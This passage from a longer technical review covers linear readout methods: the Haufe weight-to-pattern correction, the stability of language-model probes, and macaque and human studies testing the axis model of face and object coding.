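It is just as easy to make the opposite error and take a zero weight to mean that a channel has no signal. If x₁ is the pure signal and x₂ is the signal plus noise, the best readout is (1, 0), even though the second channel also contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues describe a surgeon who, by using classifier weights to decide where to cut, could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

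Their correction is the Haufe transformation, described earlier for a single decoded variable. Its general form converts a table of readout weights W, with one column per decoded variable, into a table of activation patterns:

A = ΣW(Σ_ŝ)⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the units and Σ_ŝ is that of the decoded values. Each entry of the pattern shows how strongly, and with which sign, a unit's activity varies with the decoded value. The formula follows from writing the activity as **x** = A**ŝ** + **ε** and requiring that the remainder **ε** be uncorrelated with the decoded values **ŝ**. For Haufe and colleagues' classifier, it gives a multiple of (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second channel.

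Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The signal was in two corners of the grid, and a stronger distractor was in two, one of which overlapped with the signal. Logistic regression weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero, raised the correlation to 0.65, and penalizing the squared weights raised it to 0.76. The activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. With or without a penalty, the weights were large in the corner that contained only the distractor, and they were so consistent across datasets that a statistical test would have found them significant. Neither a penalty nor a significance test therefore ensures that weights show where the signal is.

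When the weights come from least squares, the correction cancels the matrix inverse and leaves the covariance of each unit with the target. An experimenter could have computed that covariance one unit at a time without fitting a decoder. The pattern also includes units whose activity varies with anything correlated with the target, such as sentence length in the earlier example of true and false sentences. If the decoder works badly, its pattern describes a poor estimate of the variable, so Haufe and colleagues advise checking decoding accuracy before interpreting the pattern.

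The difference between weights and patterns is large in language models too. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights, the activation pattern and the difference of class means for each of 150 probes. The pattern and the difference of means were nearly identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

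The weights also varied more with the training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 for the weights in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, against 0.99 for the patterns and the differences of means. Any two training sets shared three quarters of their questions, so even estimates made of pure noise would have had a cosine of roughly 0.75. The weights were therefore much less stable than they appear from a cosine of 0.82.

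### More units than stimuli

Probes often have more weights than training examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes for several categories of moral concern, using 32 pairs of examples and 2,048 units for each probe. The 64 examples span at most 64 dimensions of activity space, so the weights can change along at least 1,984 other dimensions without affecting any training score. These changes affect the scores of new examples.

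A penalty on the squared weights sets the undetermined part of the direction to zero, since that part adds length without improving the fit. The estimated direction is therefore always a weighted sum of the training activations. Leask and Al Moubayed found that they could rewrite probe directions as weighted sums of as few as 10 activations without losing task performance. The penalty makes the estimate unique but not necessarily correct, because if the true readout direction has a component outside the span of the training activations, no estimate of this kind can recover that component.

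A probe can be accurate even when its direction is noisy, because many different boundaries separate two well-spaced classes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measures this noise by bootstrap resampling, which draws 32 pairs at random with replacement and refits the probe. It repeats this 200 times and counts a direction as stable if the refitted directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original.

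That threshold is lenient. A resample of 32 pairs contains about 20 different pairs on average, so the refitted and original directions share much of their data. Even if the activations were noise vectors at right angles to one another and the labels were meaningless, the expected cosine would be between about 0.7 and 0.8, depending on the penalty. Fitting a direction to each half of the stimuli and comparing the two is a stricter test, since directions fitted to such noise would have a cosine near zero.

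Real activations are spread unevenly across directions, which can raise cosines between unrelated vectors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* notes this problem in late layers. Repeating the split-half test with shuffled labels gives a baseline for the result.

A few units with very large activations can also distort cosines. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probe directions in a base model and its successor. In one comparison, the raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across folds because such units dominated them. Expressing both directions on a scale set by the same standard deviations reduces the problem. If each probe was trained on separately standardized inputs, first dividing each weight by the matching standard deviation returns both probes to raw coordinates.

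Different estimators can produce different directions from the same data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five types of probe for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, and interprets cosines well below 1 as different directions. However, probes with different vectors may still read out nearly the same thing. In the running example, the vectors (1, 3) and (9, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, but the projections onto them have a correlation of 0.78. This correlation is a cosine weighted by the covariance of the inputs, and it measures whether two probes agree better than the unweighted cosine does.

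Results can also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for syntax with three seeds. Accuracy was 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for the base version of the language model Gemma-4 E4B, and never below 0.979 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, so a single run would have been misleading only for Gemma.

Some of this variation is avoidable. The penalized logistic objective has exactly one minimum, so the starting weights don't matter if the fitting program runs until it reaches that minimum. Mehrafarin and Konstas continued until every entry of the gradient, the slope of the objective, was at most 10⁻⁶ in magnitude. With the fit run this far, a seed can affect the direction only through the choice of data, so the remaining variation is a fair measure of how much the direction depends on the sample.

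### Choosing the penalty and the layer

An experimenter has to choose a penalty, a number of components or a layer, and picking the one with the best test score makes that score too high. Suppose a network has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them would classify 70 percent of new stimuli correctly. On a test set of 100 stimuli, each score would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points by chance. If the errors were independent across layers, the best of the 32 scores would average about 79 percent. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but not zero.

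Nested cross-validation chooses the penalty without using the test data. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions for each task into five folds. To test the probe on one fold, they set it aside and tried eight penalties, from 10⁻⁴ to 10³, on the other four. Each time, they trained on three folds and measured AUROC on the fourth. They then refitted the probe on all four folds with the best penalty and scored it on the fold they had set aside. They kept all the hidden states from one question in the same fold, because states from the same chain of reasoning resemble one another and a random split would have put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

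The same procedure can select a layer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) chooses both the layer and the number of partial least squares dimensions by their average score on held-out folds instead of their training score. This avoids favoring a layer just because its probe overfits, but the selected score is still slightly too high if the same folds are also used for the final result. Using an outer set of folds or a separate test set for the final result removes that bias.

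Reporting results for every candidate layer shows how much the choice of layer matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas reported three late layers of each model. In LLaMA, the mean AUROC was 0.819 at layer 27, 0.836 at layer 29 and 0.838 at layer 31, and in Qwen the three layers differed by only 0.002. Their main results used the middle layer of each set, and using the best layer instead would have barely changed them.

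## Decoding faces from neurons and testing the one-axis account

Chang and Tsao used two simple estimators, a response-weighted average for each cell's preferred axis and least squares for the readout. Their decoder worked well, but most of their evidence that a face cell projects faces onto one axis comes from later tests of single cells.

### From spike counts to portraits

Chang and Tsao used brain scans to locate the face patches in two macaques. They then recorded from patch AM and from two patches earlier in the pathway, the middle lateral and middle fundus patches (ML/MF). They kept only neurons that fired at least about twice as much to faces as to other objects, which left 205 cells, 106 in ML/MF and 99 in AM.

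The monkey kept its eyes on a small spot while the 2,000 synthetic faces appeared for 150 milliseconds each, separated by 150 milliseconds of gray screen. One pass through the set took at least ten minutes, and each cell's recording included three to five passes. A cell's response to a face was the number of spikes it fired between 50 and 300 milliseconds after the face appeared.

Most cells had ramp-shaped tuning, meaning their firing rose or fell steadily from one extreme of a feature to the other. *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) had already reported such ramps in the middle face patch for features of cartoon faces, such as the distance between the eyes. In Chang and Tsao's data, the average cell's firing varied significantly with about 6 of the 50 features. ML/MF cells depended more on shape, and AM cells more on appearance.

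Ramps suit a linear decoder. For each feature, Chang and Tsao fitted

f = b + w₁r₁ + … + w₂₀₅r₂₀₅

to the responses to 1,999 faces, used the weights to predict the feature's value for the remaining face, and repeated this with each face left out in turn. The face model then turned the 50 predicted values into a picture. The pictures decoded from AM alone strongly resembled the faces on the screen, and adding ML/MF improved them.

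To test how well they could decode whole faces, they drew a group of faces at random, decoded one of them, and checked whether the decoded point was closer to the correct face than to any other in the group. With all 205 cells and groups of 40 faces, the decoded point was closest to the correct face about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by chance. When they fixed the number of cells at 99, a mixture from both regions did better than cells from either region alone, as expected if the regions carry different information.

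A decoder can identify a face among random faces without recovering its features very accurately. Chang and Tsao scaled the features to a total variance of 1. If a least-squares decoder explained only half the variance of every feature, the decoded point would have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the correct face and 1.5 from an unrelated one. Picking one person out of 40 who look alike would be much harder.

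Two decoders without a linear model did much worse. One returned the training face whose population response was most similar to the new response, and the other averaged the 50 faces with the most similar responses. In 50 dimensions, even the nearest of 1,999 faces is usually far from the face being decoded, whereas regression can return a combination of features that no training face had.

Chang and Tsao also asked 78 people online to judge the reconstructions. In each trial, participants chose which of two faces, the one the monkey had seen or a distractor, was more similar to the reconstruction. They chose correctly 88.3 percent of the time when the distractor was random, and 69.6 percent when it was whichever of 39 other faces was closest to the reconstruction in face space. Guessing would give 50 percent. Choosing strictly by distance in face space would have scored about 75 percent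 in the harder version, because the distractor was closer to the reconstruction than the correct face was in about a quarter of these trials. People's judgments therefore agreed fairly well with the distance measure.

### Why good decoding leaves the single cell open

Many theories of object recognition use units that respond most to one stored example and less to anything farther from it. A population of such units can support a perfect linear decoder. Suppose two units respond according to the squared distance between a face **f** and an example, with **e** as the first unit's example and −**e** as the second's:

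r₁ = k − |**f** − **e**|²

r₂ = k − |**f** + **e**|²

Subtracting the second response from the first leaves 4**e**·**f**, so the readout direction (1, −1) recovers the projection of the face onto **e** exactly, although neither unit computes a projection.

Chang and Tsao found a similar effect in a simulation of 2,000 units that responded to distance from an example. Linear combinations of the 50 features fitted the first 40 principal components of the population's activity very well, but they did not fit any individual unit as well. An experimenter who looked only at linear readouts of this population could easily conclude that its units were linear.

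Ramp-shaped tuning does not rule out an exemplar model either. If a unit's exemplar is an extreme face, all ordinary faces lie on the same side of it, and the unit's response rises steadily as a face moves toward it. The exemplar model then differs from the axis model only in how the response changes when a face moves at right angles to that direction. The table shows how much the distance to the exemplar changes when a face moves one unit of distance away from the average, toward the exemplar or sideways.

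| Distance of the example from the average face | Change when moving toward it | Change when moving sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | +0.41 |
| 2 | −1.00 | +0.24 |
| 5 | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| 20 | −1.00 | +0.02 |

As the example moves farther away, the sideways effect disappears and the exemplar model turns into the axis model. An experiment can therefore rule out examples only within some range of faces. In Chang and Tsao's units, a typical face was about 1 unit from the average, and all 200 photographed people were within 2 units of it. An example more than 2 units away would be unlike any face in their database.

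### Flat tuning in the null space

The axis model predicts a flat response across a cell's null space. Chang and Tsao first tested this with the responses they already had. For each AM cell, they computed the response-weighted average, generated 2,000 random axes, and made each one orthogonal to that average. They kept the 300 axes along which the faces varied most, then averaged the cell's tuning curves along them. They used only the 25 appearance features because AM cells respond weakly to shape, so including shape could have produced flat curves even if the axis model were wrong.

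This analysis cannot detect a ramp. Let **a** be the response-weighted average of the faces and **v** any axis orthogonal to it. If r is the cell's response to face **f**, the slope of the response along **v** is proportional to the mean of r(**v**·**f**), which equals **v**·**a** times the mean response. Since **v**·**a** is zero, the slope is zero whatever the cell computes. The test can still detect curvature, which the exemplar model predicts because moving a face in either direction along **v** takes it farther from the exemplar.

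To estimate how much curvature to expect, Chang and Tsao simulated an exemplar unit for each recorded cell, using one of the 200 photographed people as its example. A second kind of unit stored 81 pictures of one person, from nine views and at nine positions, and responded according to the picture most similar to the stimulus. They matched every simulated unit to a real cell in noise and in sparseness, a measure of how few faces drive the cell, because both affect how curved a tuning curve looks.

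Both kinds of simulated unit had clear bell-shaped curves, while the AM cells' curves were nearly flat. The difference was significant for cells of low, medium and high sparseness. The AM cells' curves were also flatter than those of simulated units whose examples were extreme faces, 2 units from the average. ML/MF cells gave the same result when the analysis used shape features.

### Predicting responses to new faces

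The next test compared the axis and exemplar models as encoding models. Each had 50 numbers to fit, either the direction of the axis or the position of the example face, and each passed its result through a cubic polynomial. The models were similarly flexible, so a better fit could not come just from extra parameters. Chang and Tsao limited the example to within 2 units of the average face, which kept the exemplar model from approximating the axis model.

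On the same 100 held-out faces used to compare feature spaces, the exemplar model explained 41.7 percent of the variance, averaged over 32 cells, and the axis model explained 56.9 percent. The noise ceiling was about 71 percent, so the exemplar model reached 59 percent of the ceiling. It probably scored this high, even though the axis account rejects it, because the response it predicts also rises steadily across the faces when the example is distant. The axis model fell about 14 points short of the ceiling, so it misses some systematic variation in the cells' responses.

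Chang and Tsao also used simulations to explore why a brain might use axis coding. They trained a simple network to pick out one of 200 faces from the responses of either axis units or distance units. With 200 input units, distance units worked better when the face space had few dimensions, and the two were about equal once it had more than six. With only ten input units, or with a lot of noise, axis units worked better whenever the space had more than three dimensions. The readout from axis units combined many inputs, so their independent noise partly averaged out.

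### Faces built for one cell

Earlier tests had used the same faces for all cells. For the most direct test, Chang and Tsao estimated a cell's axis from its response-weighted average while they were still recording from it, then made new faces for that cell. These faces varied along the estimated axis and along the direction at right angles to it in which the original faces' appearance varied most. Twelve steps in each direction gave a grid of 144 faces. The grid extended along each direction to 1.2 times a typical face's distance from the average.

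Faces that differed along the orthogonal direction looked very different to people, but the cells' responses to them hardly changed. Across 22 cells, the variation in response along the orthogonal direction was 8.5 percent of the variation along the estimated axis. Chang and Tsao call such faces metamers, by analogy with physically different lights that look the same color.

Unlike the previous null-space test, this experiment could have failed if the estimated axes were wrong. Take the earlier unit with the true axis (1, 3), whose response-weighted average pointed along (9, 3). With randomly drawn stimuli, its response has no slope along (−1, 3), the direction orthogonal to that average. But if an experimenter moves a stimulus along (−1, 3) and changes nothing else, the response changes by −1 + 9 = 8 for each step. Chang and Tsao's estimates, made from principal components, could have had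 the same bias, in which case responses to the new faces would have changed strongly along the supposedly irrelevant direction. The small effect they found is evidence that the estimated axes were close to the true ones. However, they tested most cells along only one of the dozens of orthogonal directions available.

### Cells that seemed to code individuals

In earlier recordings from AM, some cells responded to only a few of the people in a set of photographs, whichever way their heads were turned. These cells resembled the "Jennifer Aniston" cells in the human hippocampus, which respond to pictures of one person and to that person's written name. Such cells look like strong evidence that the brain stores examples of individual faces.

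An axis followed by a steep nonlinearity can produce the same behavior. Suppose a cell fires only when a face's projection onto the axis is at least two standard deviations above the mean. If the projections are normally distributed, about 2.3 percent of faces will drive the cell. A set of 25 faces will usually contain one such face or none, and if it contains one, the cell will seem to recognize that individual. A set of 2,000 will contain about 46 such faces, which will vary widely along the other dimensions.

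Chang and Tsao found cells like this. One AM cell responded strongly to 3 faces in a sample of 25, and the three had no obvious resemblance. Across the full set of faces, the cell fired only for those at one end of its preferred axis and showed almost no tuning along an orthogonal axis. The three faces had similar projections onto the preferred axis and differed mainly in the cell's null space.

The cells' tolerance of changes in head direction has a related explanation. Chang and Tsao recorded from 46 AM cells while showing 2,000 faces in profile as well as the frontal ones. Each cell's axis for profiles resembled its axis for frontal faces in the appearance features, so a person whose frontal view had a high projection onto the cell's axis would tend to have a high projection in profile too. A linear decoder with the same weights for both views identified frontal and profile faces well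 above chance.

Chang and Tsao conclude that the face patches contain no detectors for particular people. This conclusion extends beyond their sample of 205 cells from two regions, but it fits their finding that almost every cell they tested had metamers. They suggest that the face patches measure faces and that other areas identify them. A later unit could easily detect identity by combining the projections from many axis cells and applying a threshold.

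### Adaptation, elongated tuning and unused dimensions

Neurons in the temporal cortex often respond less to frequently seen stimuli. Most of the 2,000 faces had middling values on any given feature, so this adaptation could have reduced responses in the middle of each tuning curve and flattened a bell-shaped curve. Chang and Tsao checked this in 47 AM cells by sorting trials according to the preceding face. The tuning curves were the same whether the preceding face was close to the average or far from it, and whether or not it was similar to the current face.

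That control addresses adaptation over about half a second, but not over the many minutes of a recording. The engineered faces help test for this slower adaptation because their values were evenly spaced, with the middle of the range no more common than the ends. The orthogonal tuning was still weak, although those cells had also been exposed to the original set of faces.

Another possibility is that cells store examples but are much more sensitive to some features than others. Such tuning is elongated, like a ridge, and could look flat in a noisy recording. Chang and Tsao simulated exemplar units that were up to eight times less sensitive in the orthogonal directions than along the main one, and the AM cells' tuning was even flatter. A long enough ridge with a distant peak would again be indistinguishable from an axis.

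Flatness would also mean little if the orthogonal axes consisted mostly of features that no AM cell responds to. To rule this out, they ran PCA on the cells' preferred axes to find the directions the population used, then stretched each direction according to how much it was used. The AM cells were still flatter than the simulated exemplar units.

### Cells recorded one after another

Chang and Tsao pooled separate recordings from two monkeys, so the 205 cells never formed a population in one brain. Neurons that fire together share some of their noise, which can hide a signal or help a decoder subtract the noise, as in the earlier two-channel example. Combining separate recordings removes this shared noise. The decoder also used responses averaged over several presentations, while a monkey has to recognize a face from one. The 75 percent score therefore measures what cells of this kind can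 convey, and a single brain might do better or worse from one presentation.

The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes a later study of three macaques in which Tsao and colleagues used probes that can record from hundreds of neurons at once and again reconstructed faces from the responses. Linear reconstruction evidently does not depend on the older recording method. These results do not affect the tests of single cells, which do not require a population.

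### What the constructed faces leave out

Every face in the decoding experiment came from the 50-dimensional space, so the test faces varied only in ways the decoder could represent. Later tests with photographs of real people reduced this concern for encoding models, but not for the decoder. The faces were also all unfamiliar to the monkeys, and She et al. noted in 2024 that nobody had yet tested the axis code with familiar faces.

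Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a *Commentary* on the original study, object that it never established what result would count as failure. They ask whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have worked just as well. Chang and Tsao's comparison of rival encoding models partly addresses this objection, since some models did much worse. The objection is stronger against the 75 percent decoding score, because they decoded only from face cells and had no baseline from, for example, an early visual area. Since the shape and appearance features change the pixels in regular ways, a population with no special role in face recognition might also score well.

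Rossion and Taubert also doubt that these cells matter for recognizing individuals. Monkeys need hundreds of training trials to tell other monkeys' faces apart in the laboratory, and destroying the cortex of the superior temporal sulcus, which contains many face cells, had only a small effect on their face recognition. The Transmitter notes, however, that stimulating face-selective areas distorts how primates perceive faces but not other objects. This shows that face areas contribute to perception, but not that later stages of processing use the axes as the decoder does.

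Other experiments challenge the one-axis description of the cells themselves. *Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning* varied how strongly faces departed from the average and found that cells in AM, ML and a third patch fired less to faces near it. The effect appeared after the initial burst of activity, and short-term adaptation did not explain it. If a cell prefers any departure from the average, its response rises in every direction away from the average face, whereas the one-axis account predicts no change in directions orthogonal to the cell's axis. Random faces are a poor test of this difference because, in a space of many dimensions, nearly all of them are at a similar distance from the average. The engineered faces are a better test because their grid passes close to the average face, and Chang and Tsao found little orthogonal tuning with them. But they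 counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds together, which could dilute a late effect.

*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between photographs of macaques. Cells in AM and a neighboring patch responded mainly to individual parts, with little sensitivity to particular combinations. This is consistent with an axis model, in which a cell's response is a weighted sum of parts, and a mixture of whole-face components can describe a change confined to the eyes. But the result suggests that the cells' axes are simpler to describe as local features than as principal components.

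Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found that the same kind of neuron can have either a ramp-shaped or a bell-shaped tuning curve. They recorded from the visual cortex of macaques and used the firing at a recording site to guide an image generator toward pictures that drove the site more strongly. They then varied the final picture along 10 to 20 orthogonal directions. When the search had raised firing a lot, 52 percent of the significant tuning curves were bells and 12 percent were ramps. When it had not, 25 percent were bells and 36 percent were ramps. Wang and Ponce infer that a ramp can be one side of a bell whose peak is outside the tested range.

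Wang and Ponce recorded from earlier visual areas than AM and did not record only from face cells, so their results do not contradict Chang and Tsao's measurements, but they do limit how far those measurements generalize. A face cell's response can follow one axis across the range of realistic human faces and still peak somewhere beyond that range. Even near the peaks, about half of the directions Wang and Ponce tried had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence of a null space because the responses were noisy.

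The models also differ in their predictions for the least effective stimulus. For an axis cell, this stimulus is at the opposite end of the axis from the best one and is just as specific, whereas an exemplar cell should respond equally little to anything sufficiently unlike its example. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that particular combinations of orientation, size and other properties suppress neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex. This resembles the axis prediction, though at a much earlier stage of vision.

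### Objects in the human temporal lobe

Two studies from 2026 looked for axis coding of objects in people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Cao and colleagues showed 14 patients 500 photographs, 10 from each of 50 categories, for one second each. They recorded from 1,074 sites, 692 of them in the ventral temporal cortex, the human region most comparable to the area where macaques have face patches. At each site they measured high-gamma power, the strength of electrical activity between 70 and 170 cycles per second, which reflects the average firing of neurons around the electrode.

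For each site that responded to pictures, Cao and colleagues used partial least squares regression to predict the response from the features of an image-recognition network. They fitted the regression on half of the images and correlated its predictions with the responses to the other half. A site counted as axis-coding if this correlation was higher than 95 percent of those from shuffled data. In the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe, 85 of 201 responsive sites (42 percent) met this criterion, against 5 percent expected by chance. In the neighboring left inferior temporal gyrus, 18 sites (25 percent) did. The most common preferred axis ran from natural to artificial objects, and the next most common in the fusiform gyrus separated animate from inanimate ones.

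The axes also transferred to new pictures. Eight of the patients viewed a second set of 500 photographs, drawn from a different collection and covering only ten categories. Models trained on the first set significantly predicted responses to the second at 35 percent of responsive sites in the left fusiform gyrus and 50 percent in the right. Cao and colleagues also report that the axis model explained an average of 63 percent of the variance in the fusiform gyrus, against 17 percent for a model based on categories. This is weaker evidence than the transfer result, because the average includes all responsive sites, and the model failed the held-out test at more than half of them. Much of the average fit may therefore reflect the flexibility of a model with so many features.

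Axis coding is a weaker claim here than in the macaque work, because it requires only successful linear prediction and nobody designed images to test a site's null space. High-gamma power also combines the activity of many neurons. If each neuron projects onto its own axis, their average projects onto the average of those axes. But the average can also be more linear than the individual responses. For example, neurons that switch on at different points along an axis can together produce a smooth ramp.

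Cao and colleagues did record single neurons deeper in the brain, in the amygdala and hippocampus. They used the fusiform sites' preferred axes to place the images on a two-dimensional map. Of 928 neurons in 20 patients, 106 (11 percent) fired more for images in a limited region of that map, typically 2 to 7 percent of its area. This tuning is closer to the exemplar model. It also fits Chang and Tsao's proposal that the visual cortex measures objects and later areas identify them.

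The other study recorded single neurons in the ventral temporal cortex itself. According to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026), Wadia, Tsao, Rutishauser and colleagues found that individual human neurons encoded objects along axes, as in macaques. They used the neurons' responses to reconstruct the objects patients were viewing, then asked the patients to imagine some of those objects. About 40 percent of the neurons became active again, with responses similar to those during viewing, and the team could reconstruct the imagined objects too.

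## When a neuron's axis changes

A decoder with fixed weights relies on stimuli always mapping to responses in the same way. In the equation R = SF + C, the preferred axes in S and the offsets in C must stay the same for every kind of stimulus and throughout the response. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that many face cells do not meet this condition, because their axes change about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. In Chang and Tsao's earlier experiments, each face cell had seemed to project faces onto a single axis.

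A modest change in one unit's axis can make a decoder fail. Units A and B in the earlier example had the preferred axes (3, 1) and (2, 1), and the readout direction (1, −1) gave the exact width of every face. Suppose A's axis changes to (1, 1), a rotation of about 27 degrees. After subtracting the offset of 10, the responses are width + brightness for A and 2 × width + brightness for B, so the old readout now gives −width. The decoder therefore reads every wide face as narrow, although both units still fire more to wider faces. The population has lost no information, because the new readout direction (−1, 1) recovers the width exactly.

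A change in offset or a shared change in gain does less harm because it leaves the order of the faces unchanged. If A's offset rises by 3, every decoded width rises by 3, and if both units become half as sensitive, every decoded width halves. A test of the assumption therefore has to distinguish a new direction from a new offset or gain.

The usual test is to fit axes separately for each condition and time window, compare their directions, and use each axis to predict responses in the other condition. The cosine between two axes ignores offset and gain, while the R² of the cross-prediction falls with any mismatch. Because noise also lowers the cosine, the comparison needs a baseline from axes fitted to separate halves of the data from a single condition. Shi and colleagues divided each cell's correlation between face and object axes by the average correlation within the two categories.

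Temporal generalization is a similar test that uses decoders. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* describes training a decoder at time t and testing it at time t′, for every pair of times. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that a failure to generalize indicates a new format only if the noise is stable. In the earlier two-channel example, subtracting the second channel removed the noise from the first. If the noise in the second channel changed sign, the same subtraction would double the noise, even though the encoding of the signal had not changed.

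### Two axes in one cell

According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, the project began with the question of whether a model trained only on non-face objects could predict a face cell's responses to faces. There was some reason to expect that it could, because Vinken, Prince and colleagues had found in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* that cells' responses to objects predicted how selective the cells were for faces.

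Shi and colleagues recorded from patches ML and AM in three macaques. Their main stimulus set contained 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of other objects, each shown for 150 milliseconds. They described each picture with 60 principal components of AlexNet's fc6 layer, then used least squares to fit one axis to each cell's responses to faces and another to its responses to objects. For these first fits, they averaged the responses from 50 to 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

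The main analysis of ML covered 151 of the 563 units recorded in one monkey. These units responded to the pictures, and more strongly to faces. Each had a face axis and an object axis that both predicted held-out responses within their own category. This selection ensures that the two axes don't differ just because one is pure noise. It also limits the results to well-fitted face cells, rather than every neuron near the probe.

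Axes fitted to faces explained none of the variance in responses to objects, and vice versa. Shi and colleagues also plotted the axes in the first two dimensions of the object space, where faces occupy one quadrant. The object axes mostly pointed toward that quadrant (standard deviation 37 degrees), while the face axes scattered widely (82 degrees). In one cell, the two axes pointed in opposite directions, yet each explained more than half of the variance for its own category.

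These results are compatible with the finding of Vinken and colleagues. If a cell's object axis points toward faces, the cell will tend to fire more to faces than to objects, so its responses to objects predict how selective it is for faces, though not which faces will drive it most.

### What averaging over time hides

Shi and colleagues then refitted both axes in a sliding window of 20 milliseconds. The face and object axes were positively correlated between 50 and 100 milliseconds, and negatively correlated after that. The object axis had settled by 60 milliseconds and kept its direction, while the face axis did not settle until 118 milliseconds. The face axis clearly reversed in the top two dimensions in 62 percent of ML cells and 57 percent of AM cells, and the reversal came later in AM.

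Averaging the responses over time had hidden this change in axis because least squares is linear in the responses. If an early and a late window are equally long, the axis fitted to the average response is the average of the two axes. A cell with the axis (2, 0) early and (−2, 2) late would have an average axis of (0, 1). It would seem unresponsive to the first feature, even though that feature affects it strongly in both windows. Across a population, the components that reverse largely cancel, and the axes that remain can point in almost any direction. Shi and colleagues think this averaging probably explains the scattered face axes in their first analysis.

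Chang and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so their preferred axes are averages of this kind too. Their decoder still works because they trained and tested it on the same window. But their metamers, faces that produce similar spike counts, may not produce similar responses at each moment. In the example, two faces that differ only in the first feature would give equal counts but different time courses.

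Averaging over time can also discard a lot of information about objects. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, recorded electrical signals from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys viewing 1,000 pictures from 100 categories. A linear decoder identified the category from time-averaged activity with 24.6 percent accuracy. A small recurrent network, which processes the activity step by step, reached 42.5 percent. The same network scored only 25.4 percent when trained on the averages, so its extra flexibility does not explain the gain. Shuffling the time steps during training reduced its accuracy to 30 percent, which suggests that their order matters.

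### Could a cell with a fixed axis give the same result?

A linear model can fail when it has to extrapolate, and faces occupy only a small part of the object space. The 60 components also captured less of the variance in fc6 activations for faces (62 percent) than for objects (81 percent). The missing features could bias the face and object fits differently, so that a neuron with a single axis appears to have two.

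To check this, Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on the 126 most face-selective units in AlexNet's fc6 layer. Each unit has a single axis because the object space comes from that layer's activations. If extrapolation alone explained the result, the analysis would have separated these units' face and object axes too, but the two axes were correlated.

The artificial units do not rule out curved tuning. Suppose a neuron's response rises from objects toward faces, peaks near the typical face and then falls. Its object axis would point toward faces and its face axis could point back toward objects, even if the neuron's tuning never changed. The time course is better evidence against this explanation, because a fixed curve would give the same two axes in every time window, whereas the measured face axes agreed with the object axes at first.

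The strength of the response does not explain the switch either. The cells responded 1.29 times as strongly to the 100 most effective objects as to the 100 least effective faces, but their axis changed only for the faces. Adaptation is also an unlikely cause, because simulated one-axis cells kept similar axes when Shi and colleagues raised the cells' firing thresholds. The results were much the same in a feature space taken from a face-recognition network, so they do not depend on AlexNet.

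The cause of the switch is less certain. Shi and colleagues attribute it to connections within each patch and argue that ML cannot be copying AM, because ML switches first. But that timing does not rule out feedback from AM's initial response, and Tsao told The Transmitter that the team does not yet have "clinching evidence". *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo, 2018) had reported a similar reversal and explained it by feedback. The researchers compared responses to pictures of faces with the parts in typical and atypical positions. In the posterior inferior temporal cortex, 66 percent of 115 recording sites responded more strongly to the typical arrangement at 60 to 90 milliseconds, but only 34 percent did at 100 to 130 milliseconds. In their model, the later activity signals a mismatch between the parts and a prediction from higher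 areas.

### Decoding across the switch

For the reconstructions mentioned earlier, Shi and colleagues trained linear decoders on early responses, late responses or both. With few cells, the early responses gave the best reconstructions, but with many cells the late and combined responses did better. The researchers suggest that the early axes are similar across cells and mainly help to detect a face, while the later, more varied axes help to tell faces apart. In line with this, capturing 90 percent of the variance in the population's responses to faces took 79 dimensions for the early responses and 91 for the late ones.

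A decoder trained on one window failed completely to reconstruct the face from the other. Both windows contained information about the face, but a decoder needed different weights to extract it from each.

The decoding results show that late responses carry more information about identity, but they do not show how the monkey uses that information. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist outside the team, told The Transmitter that the switch could instead reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience.

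Hesse and Tsao later found that activity can also alternate between two stimuli while both remain in view. According to Perfil's *Lo que vemos y lo que ignoramos* (2026), they showed a different face to each eye of a macaque, which usually makes one face dominate perception. Activity switched between patterns for the two faces about 15 times a second, and the researchers could reconstruct one face or the other from each interval, whereas a decoder that averaged over a whole second would mix the two faces.

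### Familiar faces

The axis can also depend on what the animal has learned. She and colleagues recorded from AM and from two face patches beyond it, PR and TP. PR is in the perirhinal cortex, a region important for visual memory, and TP is at the tip of the temporal lobe. They showed monkeys 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces mixed with 36 familiar ones. The monkeys knew some of the familiar monkeys personally and had seen the others in pictures and videos every day for at least a month.

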